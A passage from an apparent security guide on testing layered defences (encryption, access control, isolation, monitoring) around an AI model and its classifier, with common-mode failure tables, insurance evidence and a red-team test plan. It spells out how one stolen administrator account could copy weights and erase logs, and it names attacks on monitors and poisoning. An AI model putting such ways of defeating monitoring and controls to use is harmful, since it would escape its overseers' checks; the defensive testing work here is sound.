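Suppose one administrator account controls the HSM's access rules, the assignment of roles and the log server. Someone who steals the account's password can approve their own request for the model's key, copy the weights, give themselves the release approver role and delete the logs of these actions. That one password is enough to defeat three of the four layers, namely encryption, access control and monitoring.

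The arithmetic is the same as for the theft of two approvers' credentials, but the effect is larger. In an invented example, four independent layers each miss 5% of attacks, so all four together miss about six in a million. If one attacker in 200 has the administrator account, which defeats all four layers, together they miss about 0.5% of attacks, or 800 times as many.

To find such causes, the team can list what each layer needs to work, including accounts, machines, software, keys and suppliers, and then examine anything that appears on more than one list.

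| Shared component | What an attacker could do with it | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator account for keys, roles and logs | copy the model and erase the evidence | give each power to a different person, with a separate hardware key |
| The identity server | issue a valid token for any service | make the HSM demand a second proof that this server can't produce |
| The system that builds and signs software | release an altered parser and an altered monitor together | build and sign the monitoring software elsewhere |
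| The clock service | turn clocks back so that expired tokens work again, and confuse the order of events in the logs | use several time sources and raise an alarm when they disagree |

Layers that are separate in the design may still fail together. Littlewood and Strigini quote the example of two encryption methods that use the same key, where breaking one gives the attacker the other. Three administrator accounts have the same weakness if one person keeps all three passwords on the same laptop. In a small organisation that can't spare three administrators, control of the logs is the most important power to separate, because without the logs nobody can work out what an attacker did with a stolen account.

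An assessor can test whether the layers work together by logging in to a copy of the system with each administrator account in turn and trying to read a model's key, assign a role, change a network rule and delete a log entry. No account should be able to do more than one of these, and the log server should reject every attempt to delete an entry.

### Evidence from organisations that combine controls

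Insurance claims give some indication of whether organisations with several controls suffer fewer attacks in practice, which product tests and arithmetic can't show. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have basic technical controls in five areas, including firewalls, access control and malware protection. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), cites a National Cyber Security Centre figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. On the day the evaluation came out, the cybersecurity minister said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim.

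The comparison has a serious weakness, because organisations choose whether to get certified. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, or fewer than 1%, held a certificate in February 2024. DSIT acknowledges that scheme users may already have been more inclined towards security, and many told the researchers that they would probably have introduced the controls anyway. Scheme users also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been in the scheme. According to the evaluation, this suggests that they understand the risks better, but worried organisations may also be more likely to join.

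The size of this bias is unknown. If careful organisations would have made half as many claims as others even without the controls, an 80% difference would mean that the controls prevented 60% of the claims these organisations would otherwise have made. The controls would have had no effect only if careful organisations would have made a fifth as many claims as others without the controls. That seems unlikely, so the controls probably help, though by less than the headline figures.

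An insurer could make a fairer comparison by looking at claims before and after certification for organisations that first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, since their reason had little to do with how careful they were. About 35% of the users in DSIT's survey said they got certified for this reason.

Even that wouldn't show which controls were effective or whether they depended on one another. The evaluation also cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls together dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities that an attacker could reach from the internet. But the scheme is meant to stop common, unskilled attacks, and the study counted vulnerabilities rather than break-ins, so an attacker could still get in through just one of the remaining 1%.

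### A test for the example organisation

The NSS tests, the *Landseer* experiments and the insurance figures do not compare a security model with and without encryption, access control, isolation and monitoring. The example organisation has to make that comparison itself, using copies of its system and the classifier.

The team starts with six goals for the testers, taken from the threat model. For each goal, one layer should stop the testers from reaching it, and the table's last column gives the expected result if that layer fails.

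| The testers' goal | What should stop them | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights on a stolen backup disk | encryption | they succeed and nobody notices |
| Copy the stored weights with an ordinary employee's account | access control | encryption still hides the weights |
| Change the week's labels with the same account | access control | the training system rejects the signature |
| Reach the log store from inside the file parser | isolation | the log store refuses, since the parser has no credentials |
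| Make the assistant disconnect 40 computers at once | the fixed hourly limit | an alarm sounds during the first disconnections |
| Replace the classifier with a stolen administrator credential | the second person's approval | the known-answer tests raise an alarm |

The testers make 50 varied attempts at each goal with every layer working, or 300 in all. They then repeat the 300 attempts four times, with a different layer out of action each time. Literally switching a layer off can break the system, so the team simulates its failure:

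- For encryption, the testers receive the data key and the key for signing labels.
- For access control, they receive a token that permits the action, and the hourly limit and second approval no longer apply.
- For isolation, the parser runs in an ordinary container with no network rules.
- For monitoring, the system records alarms but nobody sees them.

An attempt counts as a joint miss if the testers reach their goal and nobody reads an alarm within 30 minutes. For every attempt, the team records what each layer did, how far the testers got and how long the first alarm took. The team must also decide beforehand how to count cases that a layer refers to a person instead of blocking. These cases count as stopped only if someone is on duty to deal with them, so the team should calculate the results twice, once counting them as stopped and once as not stopped.

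Comparing the rounds shows what each layer contributes. If the number of joint misses stays the same without isolation, either the other layers stop the same attacks or the six goals don't test isolation properly. If one layer's failure produces dozens of joint misses, the system depends on that layer alone. The stolen disk should give this result for encryption, and the team may decide to accept that dependence.

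Testing the second goal could show that encryption and access control fail together. The attack table counts them as separate obstacles to copying the weights, but the HSM relies on the access rules. If the testers' token works for both the HSM and the storage, they get the weights in readable form. The organisation can fix this by issuing tokens that each work for only one of the two.

When one layer blocks an attempt, the team can't see how the later layers would have performed. To measure overlap, the team needs another round in which every layer records its decision but lets the attempt continue. Suppose access control and monitoring each miss 30 of the 300 attempts. If their misses were independent, we would expect three attempts to be missed by both. If both miss 12, the dependence factor is 12/3 = 4, and the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is about 2% to 7%. The 1%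 expected under independence is outside that interval, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. The team should look at what those 12 attempts have in common.

Removing one layer at a time also does not show what happens when two are lost at once. Four layers form six pairs, so testing every pair would require another 1,800 attempts. The team can save time by testing only the combinations that a real event would cause, such as the loss of every layer that one administrator account can turn off.

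### What 300 attempts without a miss can prove

Suppose all 300 attempts fail when every layer is working. If the true joint miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. For r = 1%, that is 4.9%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't claim that the rate is zero. A single miss would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Yang likewise gives only a limit, not an estimate, for combinations without a joint miss.

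The limit for each goal is much weaker, because 50 attempts without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 5.8%. To show that the overall rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers use 30 different methods and make ten nearly identical attempts with each, they may learn little more than they would from 30 attempts. The limit is then closer to 9.5% than to 1%. The team therefore learns more by trying new methods than by repeating old ones, and it should report how many different methods it used.

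The result applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample, and none of the six goals involves an evasive file, poisoning that hides one malware family or a false summary that reads normally. The four layers have no effect on these attacks, so including them in the sample would produce a joint miss almost every time they fooled the model. The team should test these attacks separately and report the results next to the 1% figure, or readers may assume that the figure covers them.

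Real attackers don't choose their methods at random, so after the 300 fixed attempts, the testers should spend several days using the results to look for a way through all the layers. If they find one that works every time, the joint miss rate is 100% for any attacker who knows it, regardless of the earlier results.
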